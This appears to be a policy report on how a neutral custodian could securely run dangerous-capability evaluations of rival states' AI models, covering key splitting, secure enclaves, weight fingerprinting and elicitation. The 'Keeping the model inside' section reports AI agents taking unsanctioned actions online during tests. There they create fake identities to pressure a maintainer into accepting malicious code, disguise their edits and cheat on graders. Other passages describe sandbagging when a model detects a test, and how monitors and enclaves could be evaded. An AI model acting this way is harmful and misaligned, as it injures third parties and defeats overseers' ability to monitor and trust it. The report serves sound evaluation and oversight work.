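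Replacing items also makes scores harder to compare from year to year, since a model might score higher only because the new items are easier. Examination boards deal with this by using item-response theory, which estimates the difficulty of each item separately from the ability of whoever answers it. *FUSE* (2026) already scores models' dangerous knowledge this way, using a bank of questions. A custodian could estimate the difficulty of each new item by running it on open-weight models on its own machines, so that nobody outside would see it. The same runs would show when a topic had saturated, because even the weaker open models would start to get every item right.

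Secrecy also prevents outsiders from judging the test. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* argues that benchmarks are the only biology tests whose results readers can clearly interpret, because example questions are usually available. A custodian could publish a few retired proxies from each topic, and set aside items that it never uses in ordinary runs, as MLCommons does with its AILuminate benchmark.

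### Splitting the key

The custodian would keep the pool encrypted, and the governments would care most about who could decrypt it. If the director held the only key, a bribe or a court order could expose the whole pool. The usual solution is to split the key into shares and require a minimum number of holders, called a quorum, to act together.

In 1979 Adi Shamir, an Israeli cryptographer, published the standard method for splitting a key among several holders. For a quorum of two, the key is the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis of a graph, and each holder receives a different point on the line. Any two points fix the line and reveal the key, but infinitely many lines pass through a single point, so one holder alone cannot work out the key. A quorum of three uses a parabola, which takes three points to fix, and a quorum of four uses a cubic curve. In practice, computers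 do this arithmetic with remainders instead of ordinary numbers, so that fewer points than the quorum give no hint of the key.

The method has a long record outside weapons control. ICANN, which coordinates internet addresses, used it when it began signing the internet's central directory in 2010. ICANN gave shares of a backup key to seven people from different countries, and any five of them together could restore the key.

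A custodian for two rivals might issue five shares, one to each rival and three to others, such as Switzerland, Singapore and the custodian itself. The quorum determines how much power each rival has.

| Rule | Who can open the store | Who can block it | Lost shares it can survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any three of five | Any three holders, including the three others without either rival | Any three holders | Two |
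| Any four of five | Any four holders, so always at least one rival | Any two holders, including the two rivals together | One |
| Both rivals and two of the others | No group without both rivals | Either rival alone | None of the rivals' and one of the others' |

Under the three-of-five rule, neither rival can stop the custodian from working, but both must accept that the other three people could open the store without telling them. An intelligence service would also need to win over only three people. Under the four-of-five rule, the other three could not open the store on their own, although one rival could still open it if all three helped.

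Governments will probably ask for a rule that requires both rivals' key shares to read the pool, since this sounds like the safest arrangement. The rule would let either government block tests of the other side's models, or prevent the custodian from reopening an old run in a dispute. It would give a state little extra power over its own tests, because a state that fears a bad result can already refuse to submit its model. If relations broke down and one government destroyed its share, nobody could ever read the pool again.

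Four of five seems the best rule for items that the custodian has written or commissioned. For items that a state has sealed itself, that state should have a veto, because no government would hand over classified questions that others could open without its consent. If the state blocked access, the custodian would lose only that state's items.

A quorum controls when the store opens but not what happens afterward. If the holders combined their shares on one computer, anyone who copied the complete key from it could read everything from then on. To limit this risk, the holders' devices could use threshold decryption, in which each device does part of the decryption and the key is never assembled. Each item could also have its own key, so that the holders unlocked only the 200 drawn for a run and the other 800 stayed sealed.

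### Copies, logs and destruction

Encrypted copies are cheap to store and fairly safe, so the custodian should keep several in different countries. A fire or a hostile host government could then destroy one copy without ending the programme. The custodian should restrict readable copies, which need to exist only while somebody is writing or checking an item or a model is answering it. Writers and reviewers would work on the custodian's computers, with no network connection, printer or phone in the room. This is awkward for part-time specialists, who would have to travel to a secure site even to check 40 questions, but sending the questions to their laptops would put readable copies outside the custodian's control.

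The custodian also needs to log every opening, with the time, the item numbers, the reason and the names of the people present. The log should leave out the questions, because including them would create another copy to guard. Both governments could hold copies of the log and compare them periodically, so that nobody could delete an entry unnoticed. The log would also show how often each item had been used, which the custodian needs to know to calculate replacements.

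Before each run, the custodian could also give both governments a hash of the sampled items, made with the kind of one-way scrambling function that *Hashmarks* used for answers. If somebody later accused the custodian of swapping the questions, it could show the questions to an agreed arbiter, who would hash them again and compare the results. The custodian should add random text to the items before hashing them, so that nobody could confirm a guess at a question by hashing the guess.

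Destroying an item would mean erasing its key, which makes every encrypted copy useless. A specialised chip that holds the key can produce a signed record of the erasure. That record can't show that nobody photographed or remembered the question, so the "provable" deletion in the early LessWrong proposal can cover only the copies that the custodian knows about. This is another reason to retire the items a specialist has read when the specialist leaves.

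If the custodian erased the items too early and a government then disputed a result, nobody could repeat the test or check the reference answers. The custodian should therefore keep retired items sealed until the period for objections has ended, perhaps six months after a result, and then erase the hazardous ones. It can keep retired proxies, which are harmless and still useful for comparing old models with new ones. Run transcripts need the same store, quorum and destruction date as the hazardous items.

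## Running the test without revealing the model or the items

When the key holders unlock the items for a run, the model has to process them on some computer, and whoever controls that computer may be able to read both the items and the model. A custodian could run the test in five main ways, which differ mostly in whom each state has to trust.

### Five routes compared

The custodian could send its questions to the developer's own interface, as an ordinary customer does. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) calls this black-box access, because the tester sees only the model's answers. The developer can read every question and can withdraw the access. In September, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security* (Kelly, 2026) cited reports that the two companies would not let Britain's AI Security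 Institute (AISI) test their new models. It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit one. A custodian that also served Beijing would be unlikely to get better access than an ally's institute.

The developer could instead send its weights to a custodian's site that has no connection to the outside world. A model with a trillion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights) takes up one terabyte if each parameter is stored in one byte. That fits on a portable drive, so the weights would be easy to deliver, and a thief who got past the guards could easily carry them away. The developer would also have to hand over the software that runs the model, which it may guard as closely as the weights. Neither state would see the other's secret, but the custodian would hold both, so both states would have to trust its staff and its host country completely. Hurel and colleagues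 consulted 39 experts and listed seven risks of outside testing. Several apply here, including theft of the model, accidental exposure and access that continues after it should have ended. Their work, which Google supported, deals with companies and private evaluators, not governments.

*Hashmarks* leaves its questions readable and hashes the answers, so the developer can run the test itself without a third party. But the developer could also train its model on the questions. The hashing protects the answers better from an individual than from a government. If a million guesses at an answer take one processor core two years, as Bricman estimated, a thousand cores need less than a day and 100,000 cores about ten minutes. The method also works only for questions with one exact answer out of a huge range of possible ones. Anyone can find the answer to a four-option question in at most four guesses,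 and a grader can't give partial credit, because a nearly right answer has a completely different hash.

Cryptography also allows computation on data that stays encrypted throughout. With homomorphic encryption, the tester encrypts a question, the developer runs its model on the encrypted text, and only the tester can decrypt the answer. With secure multi-party computation, several computers each hold meaningless fragments of the question and the weights, and together produce an answer without reassembling either. The states would have to trust only the mathematics and, in versions that need less computation, the owners of the computers not to pool their fragments.

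The obstacle is speed. PUMA, a system published in 2023, needed about five minutes to produce one token (a word or part of a word) from a model with 7 billion parameters. At that rate, writing 1,000-token answers to 200 questions would take almost two years. Researchers have since built faster systems, but even at a hundred times PUMA's speed the answers would take a week, and a model with a trillion parameters is more than a hundred times larger. For now, the method suits small jobs such as comparing two scores.

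The remaining route is the secure enclave, which costs little to run but depends on the maker of the chip.

| Route | Who can read the items, apart from their author | Who can read the weights, apart from the developer | What the states must trust | Cost of running the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's interface | The developer | Nobody | The developer's promise not to keep or use the questions | Normal |
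| Isolated custodian site | The custodian | The custodian | The custodian's staff, guards and host country | Normal, plus the site and its chips |
| Hashed answers | Everyone, except for the answers | Nobody | The slowness of guessing, and the developer's honesty in running the test | Normal |
| Secure enclave | Nobody | Nobody | The chip-maker and the operator not to collude | Under 5% extra, by the usual estimate |
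| Cryptographic computation | Nobody | Nobody | Mathematics and, in cheaper versions, participants who keep their fragments apart | Far too slow for large models |

### How an enclave keeps secrets from its operator

The owner of a rented computer could read the customer's data, or could run a different program from the one the customer asked for and send back false results. Trask and colleagues explain how an enclave deals with both problems.

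The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip, and the chip derives a private signing key from them. The manufacturer also publishes certificates that let anyone check whether a signature came from a genuine chip. Each time an enclave starts, the chip creates a separate key to encrypt everything in the enclave's memory, and it destroys that key when the enclave stops. An operator who removed the memory and examined it would find only encrypted data.

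Attestation lets the customer detect a false program. As each layer of software loads, from the firmware up to the application, the machine hashes it, and the chip signs the full set of hashes. The customer compares these hashes with the expected ones and sends the data only if they all match. The customer's request also includes a random number that must appear in the signed reply, so the operator can't pass off an old reply as a new one.

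Attestation identifies the software but doesn't establish that it is safe. If the software allowed remote logins, an administrator could log in after the chip had signed the statement and change the program. Engineers therefore use a stripped-down operating system with no remote login, keyboard or screen, and restrict the messages that applications can send out. They also try to make the software reproducible, so that anyone who builds it from the published source code gets exactly the same file. One honest person can then expose a substitution by the operator by rebuilding the software and publishing the mismatch. This would suit rivals, because an American and a Chinese laboratory could each rebuild the software without having to trust the other.

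An ordinary enclave protects one customer from the operator, but a double-blind evaluation must also protect two customers from each other. If both could read all the software, they could check that it released nothing except the result. But the developer's code for running the model may contain trade secrets, and the tester may want to hide its grading method. Trask and colleagues therefore let each side black out parts of its code. The enclave's software certifies that the hidden parts use only functions from an agreed list, none of which can send data out. The tester then knows that the hidden code cannot copy the questions to the developer, without knowing what the code calculates.

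### A double-blind evaluation step by step

The procedure that Trask and colleagues describe has seven steps, of which the mock interface is optional and can also come after the launch.

1. The developer publishes a mock interface, a fake model that accepts and returns data in the same form as the real one, so that the tester can write and try out its code.
2. One party launches the enclave and pays for it, for instance by renting it from a cloud company. The only special power this party gets is the ability to switch the enclave off.
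3. Each party asks the enclave for its signed statement and checks it independently.
4. Each party uploads its secrets through an encrypted connection that ends inside the enclave. The developer sends the weights and the code that runs the model, and the tester sends the items and the grading code.
5. Each party reviews the other's code, with the hidden parts blacked out, and approves it. Nothing runs until both have approved.
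6. The enclave runs the test.
7. The enclave releases the result to one or both parties, as they agreed beforehand, and then shuts down.

In a test between states, the custodian should launch the enclave, because a submitting state that could switch it off might stop a run that seemed to be going badly. The custodian would also upload the items it had written. For a sealed set, the state that wrote the items could send them directly into the enclave, and the custodian would only look after the machine.

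The approval step lets each side veto any run, and it also takes most of the time. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes a 2024 rehearsal by Anthropic, the British institute and OpenMined, the American non-profit that develops PySyft, which coordinates the steps. The rehearsal involved nothing secret, since the model was GPT-2, whose weights are public, and the test was a five-row sample of a biology dataset. Creating and approving the computation took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on the same call. Moving the data, running the model and returning the result took only 1 minute and 11 seconds of that. In 2026, Trask and colleagues still found that legal agreements and code review delayed them more than computing did.

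NCC Group (2025), a security company, reviewed Google's Private AI Compute, a service that processes data from phone apps. Ten consultants spent 100 person-days on the review, and the technical work ran from April to September. They did not examine the underlying confidential computing platform, which uses AMD chips. Two governments would take far longer to review a custodian's software. The custodian would do better to have both governments approve one fixed set of software, perhaps once a year, so that only the weights and the test items changed between runs. A developer with an unusual model would still need a fresh review.

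### The Gemini pilots

Google DeepMind used the method with real secrets in 2026. On 27 August, Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) announced in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* that outside testers had evaluated a Gemini Flash Lite model this way. They suggested that the method would be especially useful for cybersecurity tests and government testers.

Two pilots tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. AVERI, the American auditing non-profit, used questions from the reserve set of MLCommons' AILuminate benchmark, which no model had processed. The questions covered chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive hazards, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own private questions, designed to draw out content that would be harmful in Singapore. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation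 of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the enclave hid both the questions and the model's responses from Google DeepMind.

Trask and colleagues say the AVERI pilot ran on a single Google Cloud virtual machine. It had an Intel processor that encrypts the machine's main memory and one NVIDIA H100, an AI chip with 80 gigabytes of memory and its own enclave mode. They put the computing overhead at less than 5%, but that figure comes from a 2023 NVIDIA article and was not measured in the pilot. The overhead could be different for a much larger model.

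Companies already use the same technology commercially. Google Cloud has worked with Apple, Intel and NVIDIA to run part of Apple's Private Cloud Compute (Google Cloud, 2026). *Google Cloud & MLCommons launch secure MedPerf tests* (Mitchell, 2026) describes a service that evaluates medical AI on patient data without exposing the data or the model's code. So a custodian would not have to build its enclaves from scratch.

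The pilots were much simpler than a weapons-capability test. The testers checked whether the model would produce harmful content, not how much it could help an expert, and they did not give it long tasks that involved using tools and attacking a network. Long tasks are harder to fit into this procedure because the tester's code has to do far more than pass a question to the model and collect the reply.

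### What the pilots left unsolved

Gemini's software includes proprietary components, and Trask and colleagues decided that replacing them with open-source ones would take too much engineering. As a result, nobody outside Google could inspect all the code or confirm that it used only permitted functions. Google disclosed this to AVERI, which accepted it. A Chinese agency testing an American model would probably not accept it, because it would fear that the hidden code might leak the questions.

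AVERI also could not have rebuilt the operating system to check it. Google publishes the source code and the expected hashes, and outsiders have validated the build process. But each build uses private signing keys, so nobody else can produce an identical copy.

Google had developed the model and operated the computer, and its services also signed and verified the computer's attestation report. AVERI therefore had to trust Google more than the method requires in theory, although Google wanted the demonstration to succeed and had no obvious reason to cheat. For a weapons test, the custodian and both states should each check the chip's signature with their own software.

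In the general design, only overall scores leave the enclave. In the AVERI pilot, the responses left the enclave encrypted, and AVERI's staff decrypted and graded them by hand. This did no harm in a pilot, but a weapons test might produce usable instructions, and the people who read them would become a security risk. A grading program inside the enclave would avoid this but would grade less reliably.

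Most of these problems look solvable with money and time. Google could rewrite the proprietary components and separate the signing step from the build step. A government could make such changes a condition of taking part, although an American company would still have to agree to do the work.

### How many chips a large model needs

The weights of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite fitted on one chip, but those of the strongest models would not. Trask and colleagues expect frontier models to need clusters of chips with encrypted connections between them, and name this as their next goal. A model with a trillion parameters at one byte each takes up 1,000 gigabytes, so it would need at least 13 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each.

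| Parameters | Half a byte each | One byte each | Two bytes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 trillion | 7 chips | 13 chips | 25 chips |
| 5 trillion | 32 chips | 63 chips | 125 chips |

These figures cover only the weights. The chips also need memory for the text the model is working on, which can be very long in an agent task, and a custodian might want to run many tasks at once. Using newer chips with more memory, or storing each parameter in half a byte, would reduce the number of chips needed. But half-byte storage can make a model slightly worse, and the submitting state could then complain that the custodian had tested a damaged copy.

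Running a model on more chips gives an attacker more to observe, because the chips constantly pass data to one another. Even if that data is encrypted, the timing and volume of the messages may reveal something about how the model works. The 2024 pilot team identified this as a research problem for larger clusters. The risk matters more to the developer than to the owner of the test items, and a custodian could limit it by keeping the cluster in a locked room where nobody could attach measuring equipment.

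### When the chip-maker belongs to one side

Enclaves still require some trust, and Trask and colleagues do not claim otherwise. The protection fails if the operator and the manufacturer collude. Most customers can accept that, because a chip-maker that helped a cloud company spy on its clients would risk its business. The assumption that the two won't collude is much weaker between rival states. Intel, AMD and NVIDIA are American, and so are the largest cloud companies. A Chinese official would ask what happens if the American government, citing national security, secretly orders both the manufacturer and the operator to cooperate.

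The manufacturer could do this without opening the enclave. Whoever controls the signing keys can produce a valid attestation for a machine that has no enclave. The Chinese specialists would check the signature, find it genuine and upload their items to an ordinary computer that American officials could read. Rebuilding the software would not help, because the false machine would report the expected hashes. Trask and colleagues point out that the closed firmware in a chip is the same for every customer, so an operator can't alter it to target one victim. This is less reassuring when a government can give orders to the manufacturer.

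China has its own enclave technology. Hygon, whose processors descend from an AMD design, sells chips with a similar feature, and Huawei researchers have published a design for enclaves on the company's AI chips. But moving the test to Chinese hardware would only reverse the problem, because an American developer would have to load its weights into a machine that the US government would assume the Chinese government could access.

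Running every test on both kinds of hardware would help confirm the score but would weaken secrecy, since a flaw in either machine could expose all the secrets. Splitting the secrets so that neither machine held a complete copy would require going back to multi-party computation, with its delays.

A more practical pairing is to run each model on its own country's chips, inside the custodian's building. American models would use American chips and Chinese models Chinese ones, so neither developer would need to worry about a foreign manufacturer getting its weights. The test items would then be at risk, because they would have to enter a machine made in the country whose model they test. The custodian could protect them by disconnecting the machine from every network, so that even a chip with a hidden back door would have no way to send them to that country.

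The custodian needs a result, so some information has to leave the machine. The result could pass through two simple filters in a row, one built by each state, that let through only a message in the agreed format. A doctored chip could still hide information in the score, but a total out of 200 has only 201 possible values, so it can carry less than eight bits, or about one typed character. The filters would be of little use if the custodian also took out full transcripts, because a long text can hide a lot of information.

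The custodian would have to keep the machines permanently, because a doctored chip might store the items and someone could extract them after taking it away for repair. It would also have to buy the hardware itself, preferably through ordinary dealers who did not know who the customer was. It could buy more chips than it needed and let each state choose a few at random to take apart. This would probably catch a batch doctored for the custodian, but it might miss a back door present in every chip the manufacturer sells, since an H100 has 80 billion transistors and nobody can inspect them all.

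Having a neutral custodian run the test makes the original assumption more plausible. An American agency would need help from both the custodian's staff and the chip-maker to read the items. A dishonest custodian that wanted to read the American weights would need help from the American chip-maker, which would have strong reasons to refuse.

Physical attacks weaken that protection. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues mention several earlier kinds of attack on processor enclaves and argue that dealing with them helped the technology mature. Since 2025, academic researchers have also shown that someone with physical access to a server and fairly cheap equipment can defeat some enclaves, in certain cases by recovering the keys that sign attestations. Manufacturers generally don't promise to prevent such attacks. The custodian's own technicians would have physical access to its machines, so an enclave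 can't fully replace trust in them.

The custodian could reduce the risk by installing cameras and tamper-evident seals, like those in nuclear plants, and by barring anyone from entering the machine room alone. Each state could also keep a list of the chips in the building and reject attestations from any other chip, so a key stolen from a server elsewhere would be useless.

### American limits on chips

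Using Chinese chips for Chinese models would also avoid a legal problem. The United States bans the sale of its most advanced AI chips to China, and on 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department issued a rule on remote access. Tang (2026), in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*, reports that the rule took effect immediately and is meant to stop companies from getting round the ban through data centres in third countries. Data centres abroad must now identify their end users if they serve companies in countries including China, Russia, Iran and Cuba. Chip sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil face additional licensing requirements because the American government sees a higher risk that buyers there will pass the chips on.

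A Chinese developer that uploaded its model to an American enclave in Geneva would be using American chips through a third country. The rule could well apply, even though testing a model takes far less computing than training one. The custodian would therefore need an explicit exemption before running a Chinese model on American hardware. A licence condition might require the custodian to tell the US government which Chinese companies had submitted models and when. China would probably object to that, especially for unreleased models.

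The rule also affects the choice of host. Singapore has many advantages as a neutral country, but a custodian there would have to meet the additional licensing requirements to get its chips. Switzerland and Austria are not among the five countries subject to those requirements. CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) describes the measure as an interim final rule. Such rules normally take effect while the department is still collecting comments, so a government might still be able to request an exemption for a custodian.

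A custodian that wants an assurance about export controls may have to ask the White House. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, quotes a Council on Foreign Relations fellow who had "never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS", the Commerce Department bureau in charge of export controls. If the fellow is right about the rule's unusual origin, an assurance from the bureau alone would not be worth much.

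If the custodian also used Chinese chips, it would have to maintain two sets of hardware and software, and each government would have to review both. A model might also perform slightly differently on different chips, although that matters less if each model runs on the kind its developer normally uses. If a Chinese chip lacked a good enclave, the custodian's technicians might be able to read the Chinese weights, and Beijing would have to decide whether it trusted those technicians.

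### Keeping the model inside

An enclave protects secrets from people, but a strong model can still cause damage outside the machine during a capability test, as happened several times in 2026.

In July, AISI tested seven models in 122 runs on simulated computer networks. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) says that agents in ten of those runs took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations on the internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

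In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, created fake identities and used them to press a maintainer to accept the code. When someone challenged the code publicly, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm. Another agent left messages and accounts that later agents in the same test found and used, so the runs were not independent.

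The behaviour began on 25 July, but AISI noticed it only on the 28th, when its security team saw data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff then contained the incident within about an hour. AISI stresses that no model escaped its secure environment. The testers had deliberately allowed internet access so that the agents could download tools, and had switched off the developers' misuse filters to measure the models' full ability.

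Anthropic had similar trouble. Between 30 July and 9 September, it disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet.

A custodian would face worse consequences than AISI did. If a Chinese model broke into an American company from a building in Geneva, the US government might suspect that the model's owner had intended the attack or that the custodian had helped. Later models may be no less likely to attempt unsanctioned attacks like this. In September, AISI found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attempted them in simulations more often than the company's earlier models did.

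The safest option is to give the model no outside connection, which protecting the items requires anyway. But real attackers use the internet, so an isolated test may understate what a model can do in practice. A custodian could partly compensate by copying the software and documentation that a task needs onto a server inside the isolated network. The test would still miss abilities that depend on the model looking for something the testers hadn't thought of.

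The enclave also makes it harder to monitor the model. AISI learned that it needed monitoring that could follow an evaluation as it ran and block actions outside the task. In a double-blind test, the operator can't see what the model is doing, so the monitor would have to run inside the enclave, and both states would have to approve its code. It should be able to stop a run without revealing the data it monitored, because otherwise it could leak the items.

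Trask and colleagues speculate that enclaves might one day help with containment, because a model that altered its own software would no longer match the attestation and the machine would halt. Such a safeguard would not have stopped the agents in the AISI incident, which used tools and an internet connection that the testers had given them.

Some of the agents' rule-breaking came from mistakes in the test. In several runs, a badly configured prompt made the task look solvable only by breaking the rules. AISI is adding checks that a task is solvable in the intended way, but a custodian couldn't do this for sealed items that no neutral party may read. It could instead require the state that wrote the items to include a working solution for each task, which the enclave would run before starting the model. This would reduce the problem but not remove it, because some agents broke the rules even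 when they had the instructions they needed.

AISI has also found cheating in all its tests of cyber ability. A custodian should therefore keep the reference answers and the grading program in a separate enclave, out of the model's reach. It should also remove identifying details from its machines. In an experiment that AISI published in April, an open-source agent inside a sealed environment worked out the institute's name and one operator's identity, and reconstructed a timeline of some of AISI's research, even though the institute had taken precautions against this.

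After the July incident, AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests. On 1 October it announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it had tightened its controls on internet access, begun monitoring tests as they run and reassessed the design of its tests and their environments. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped with the work. AISI could then resume most of its testing, although it described these changes as only the first phase.

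The pause lasted about two months. A custodian that had each model for only 30 days, the limit in the American classified process, would miss some models entirely during a pause that long. It should therefore run its question-and-answer tests, which need no network or tools, on separate machines from its cyber tests, so that an accident in one would not stop the other.

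## Checking that the right model was tested at full strength

An IAEA inspector chooses which surfaces to wipe, but a custodian has to test whatever model the submitting state hands over. An enclave can prove which software processed the test items. That proof is of little use if the state uses a stronger model elsewhere or if the testers bring out only part of what the model can do. A state could also train the model to fail, and a capable model might underperform without such training if it detects that it is being tested.

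### Tying a result to one set of weights

*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) lists what a dishonest company selling access to a model might supply instead of the one advertised, including a smaller model from the same family, a model from another family or a retrained variant. A seller would do this to save money, whereas a submitting state would want to hide an ability. The state would therefore probably choose a retrained variant, which could match the original on everything except biology or hacking.

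The standard protection is a cryptographic commitment, which works like a fingerprint. The developer hashes the weights together with a random number and publishes the short result. According to *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026), a commitment must be both hiding, so that the fingerprint reveals nothing about the weights, and binding, so that nobody can feasibly find different weights with the same fingerprint. The random number stops outsiders from identifying the model by hashing files they already have.

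In a custodian's test, the developer would publish the fingerprint before the run. Software in the enclave would recalculate it from the weights that arrived and stop the run if the two differed. After release, the developer's data centres would make the same calculation in their own enclaves to show that the public was getting the tested model. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimated that this kind of check was one to four years away and said it was unclear whether existing AI chips could be made secure enough. It also suggested re-running parts of the training and hashing the resulting weights to link the tested model to a particular training run.

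A fingerprint matches only one exact file, and companies change their models often. OpenAI attaches a code to its answers indicating which configuration produced them. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, collected 69,600 observations of that code for six model names over two months and found that it changed for every name, including names that include a fixed date. Some of these changes probably did not involve the weights, since a service also includes standing instructions, filters and hardware.

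The custodian could fingerprint the weights alone and require a short new test whenever they changed. Brundage and colleagues recommend that audit findings expire automatically when the assumptions behind them stop being true. Compressed copies, which developers use to save memory, would have different fingerprints from the original, so the custodian could make the compressed copy inside the enclave and record both fingerprints.

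### Comparing the tested model with the one in use

Until data centres can prove which weights they load, the custodian could buy access like any other customer and check whether the answers come from the tested model. Suppose a developer answers 5% of requests with an untested model, and a check always detects that model when it is used. One random check has a 95% chance of missing the substitution. The chance that sixty independent checks all miss it is 0.95⁶⁰, or about 4.6%, so the custodian has about a 95% chance of catching the developer. For 95% confidence, the custodian needs roughly three divided by the untested model's share of the traffic, so a 1% share would take about 300 checks.

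Real checks are much less reliable. *API-TAIL* (2026), from TokenRhythm Technologies, describes a method that runs each answer through a copy of the claimed model and measures how improbable the wording is. It first adjusts for ordinary differences in settings, which shift all the answers together, and then counts the answers that still look improbable. To imitate dishonest sellers, the researchers mixed in real answers from other models. The table shows how often 200 requests were enough to detect the substitution.

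| Claimed model | Substitute | Longest answer | 5% substituted | 10% substituted | 25% substituted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | Previous release, from an outside provider | 30 tokens | 9% | 33% | 73% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Previous release, from an outside provider | 400 tokens | 19% | 69% | 98% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Previous release, from the developer's own platform | 400 tokens | 0% | 0% | 7% |
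| Gemma-4-31B-it | Cheaper model from the same family | 30 tokens | 29% | 89% | 100% |
| Gemma-4-31B-it | Cheaper model from the same family | 400 tokens | 95% | 100% | 100% |

With perfect recognition, 200 checks would almost never miss a 5% substitution. The method raised false alarms in up to 7% of audits of an honest service, so a custodian would want to repeat the test after a positive result before accusing anyone. The third row is the most worrying, because the method almost never detected that the developer was serving its own older model. A retrained variant could be even closer to the original.

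Another method needs no copy of the model after the first test. *KBF* (2026) fingerprints a model by asking for facts at the edge of its knowledge, such as obscure numbers, and comparing the answers with a reference. It detected all 155 substitutions tried. Of 28 real reseller services checked, 7 gave answers inconsistent with the model they claimed to offer. A custodian could record the reference answers during the enclave run. But a model retrained to fail at biology would still have most of its other knowledge and might pass this check.

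A much stricter check would be possible if the developer cooperated. A model normally picks each token partly at random, using numbers generated from a starting value called a seed. If the developer uses an agreed seed, the custodian can replay the answer on a trusted copy and should get almost the same text. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) found in *DiFR* that more than 98% of tokens matched exactly, with small rounding differences between machines accounting for the rest. Their method could distinguish a model from a copy compressed to half a byte per parameter almost perfectly within 300 tokens. To catch a model retrained to hide what it knows about one subject, the custodian would have to include questions on that subject, because the answers might match everywhere else.

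Ristea and Mavroudis warn that a provider who knows the checker's questions could tune a changed model to answer them as the old one did. The custodian would therefore need to vary its questions and use accounts the provider can't recognise. Even then, it could sample only what ordinary customers receive, so it would not find an untested model served only to one ministry, however many outside checks it ran.

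### Models that nobody declares

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in the RAND working paper *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, write that inspectors must check both that a state has accurately described its declared uses of AI chips and that it has no undeclared uses. Fingerprints and traffic checks help only with declared uses. To rule out undeclared ones, inspectors would have to account for the work of every known data centre and be confident that no others existed.

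Baker and colleagues describe six ways to gather that evidence: security features in the chips, devices that tap the connections between chips, sensors that measure things such as power use, whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence. The methods that rely on people could start soonest, but they work only if somebody involved speaks up or lies unconvincingly. The hardware methods still need substantial research. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) acknowledges that monitoring devices in some data centres provide no information about secret ones.

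The custodian would therefore miss a secret military model, because the state would publish no fingerprint for it and sell no access, leaving no traffic to sample. Baker and colleagues limit their scheme to work that uses thousands of chips for months. Retraining an existing model on classified weapons data could take far less computing, so even a complete version of the scheme could miss it.

The gap matters less for terrorism than for rivalry between states. A terrorist group can use only models that somebody releases, sells or fails to protect, and the custodian could test most of the released ones. A state could use a secret cyberattack model directly as a weapon, and its rival would still have to rely on its own intelligence services to find out about it.

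### What each level of access allows

A test of the right model can still understate its abilities if the testers don't get its best performance. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides outside testing into three levels, each combining access to the model, information about it and time to work on it.

| Level | What testers can do | What the developer tells them | What they can conclude |
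|---|---|---|---|
| AL1, black-box | Put questions to the model, read its reasoning, turn off filters and use versions without safety training | Basic facts, such as standing instructions and dangerous subjects in the training data | Basic assurance; they will probably find only obvious problems |
| AL2, grey-box | Also retrain the model on their own data and see the probabilities behind its words | Also its testing methods and detailed settings | A more reliable estimate of the most the model can do |
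| AL3, white-box | Also read and change the model's internal activity and retrain it in any way they choose | Also full internal test reports and details of the training data | The most accurate result, with the best chance of finding hidden abilities |

AL1 and AL2 call for at least 20 business days of testing, and AL3 calls for more. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI also treats 20 business days as appropriate for most tests, but AISI and Apollo Research, a private evaluator, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Charnock and colleagues think frontier companies could already provide AL2. They said that, as of January 2026, no outside evaluator had piloted white-box access on a closed model.

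A public account is not enough even for AL1, because safeguards can hide what a model knows. The custodian would also need a version without safety training, but its weights, and therefore its fingerprint, would differ from those of the safety-trained version. The custodian could test both versions and use the higher score, so that a developer could not gain by weakening only one.

Tools matter too, because a model that can run code and look things up may complete tasks that it cannot finish in a single reply. The number of attempts also makes a large difference. If a model solves a task one time in ten, its chance of at least one success is 65% in ten attempts and 96% in thirty. The success rate over many attempts is the fairer measure for hacking, since an attacker knows when a break-in has worked and can keep trying. It is less fair for biology, where someone following the model's advice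 might need an expensive experiment to find out which answer was right.

### Can a stranger bring out a model's full ability?

A custodian would know much less about a model than its developer does. AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* lists the main ways to raise a model's performance: better prompts, different settings, extra training, breaking safeguards, and software that gives the model tools and repeated attempts. AISI admitted that it was still far from being able to claim that it could get the best performance a well-motivated user might get from a model. AISI had the developers' cooperation, which a custodian testing a reluctant state's model might lack.

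The custodian could check its set-up by running the general coding and science tests for which the developer publishes scores. Developers have every reason to make those scores as high as possible, so if the custodian scored 20 points lower, it would know that its set-up was poor before it used any secret items. It could also ask the developer for a signed statement that the findings did not contradict the developer's internal results, as the evaluator METR received from OpenAI. The developer would find a false statement harder to explain away later than silence.

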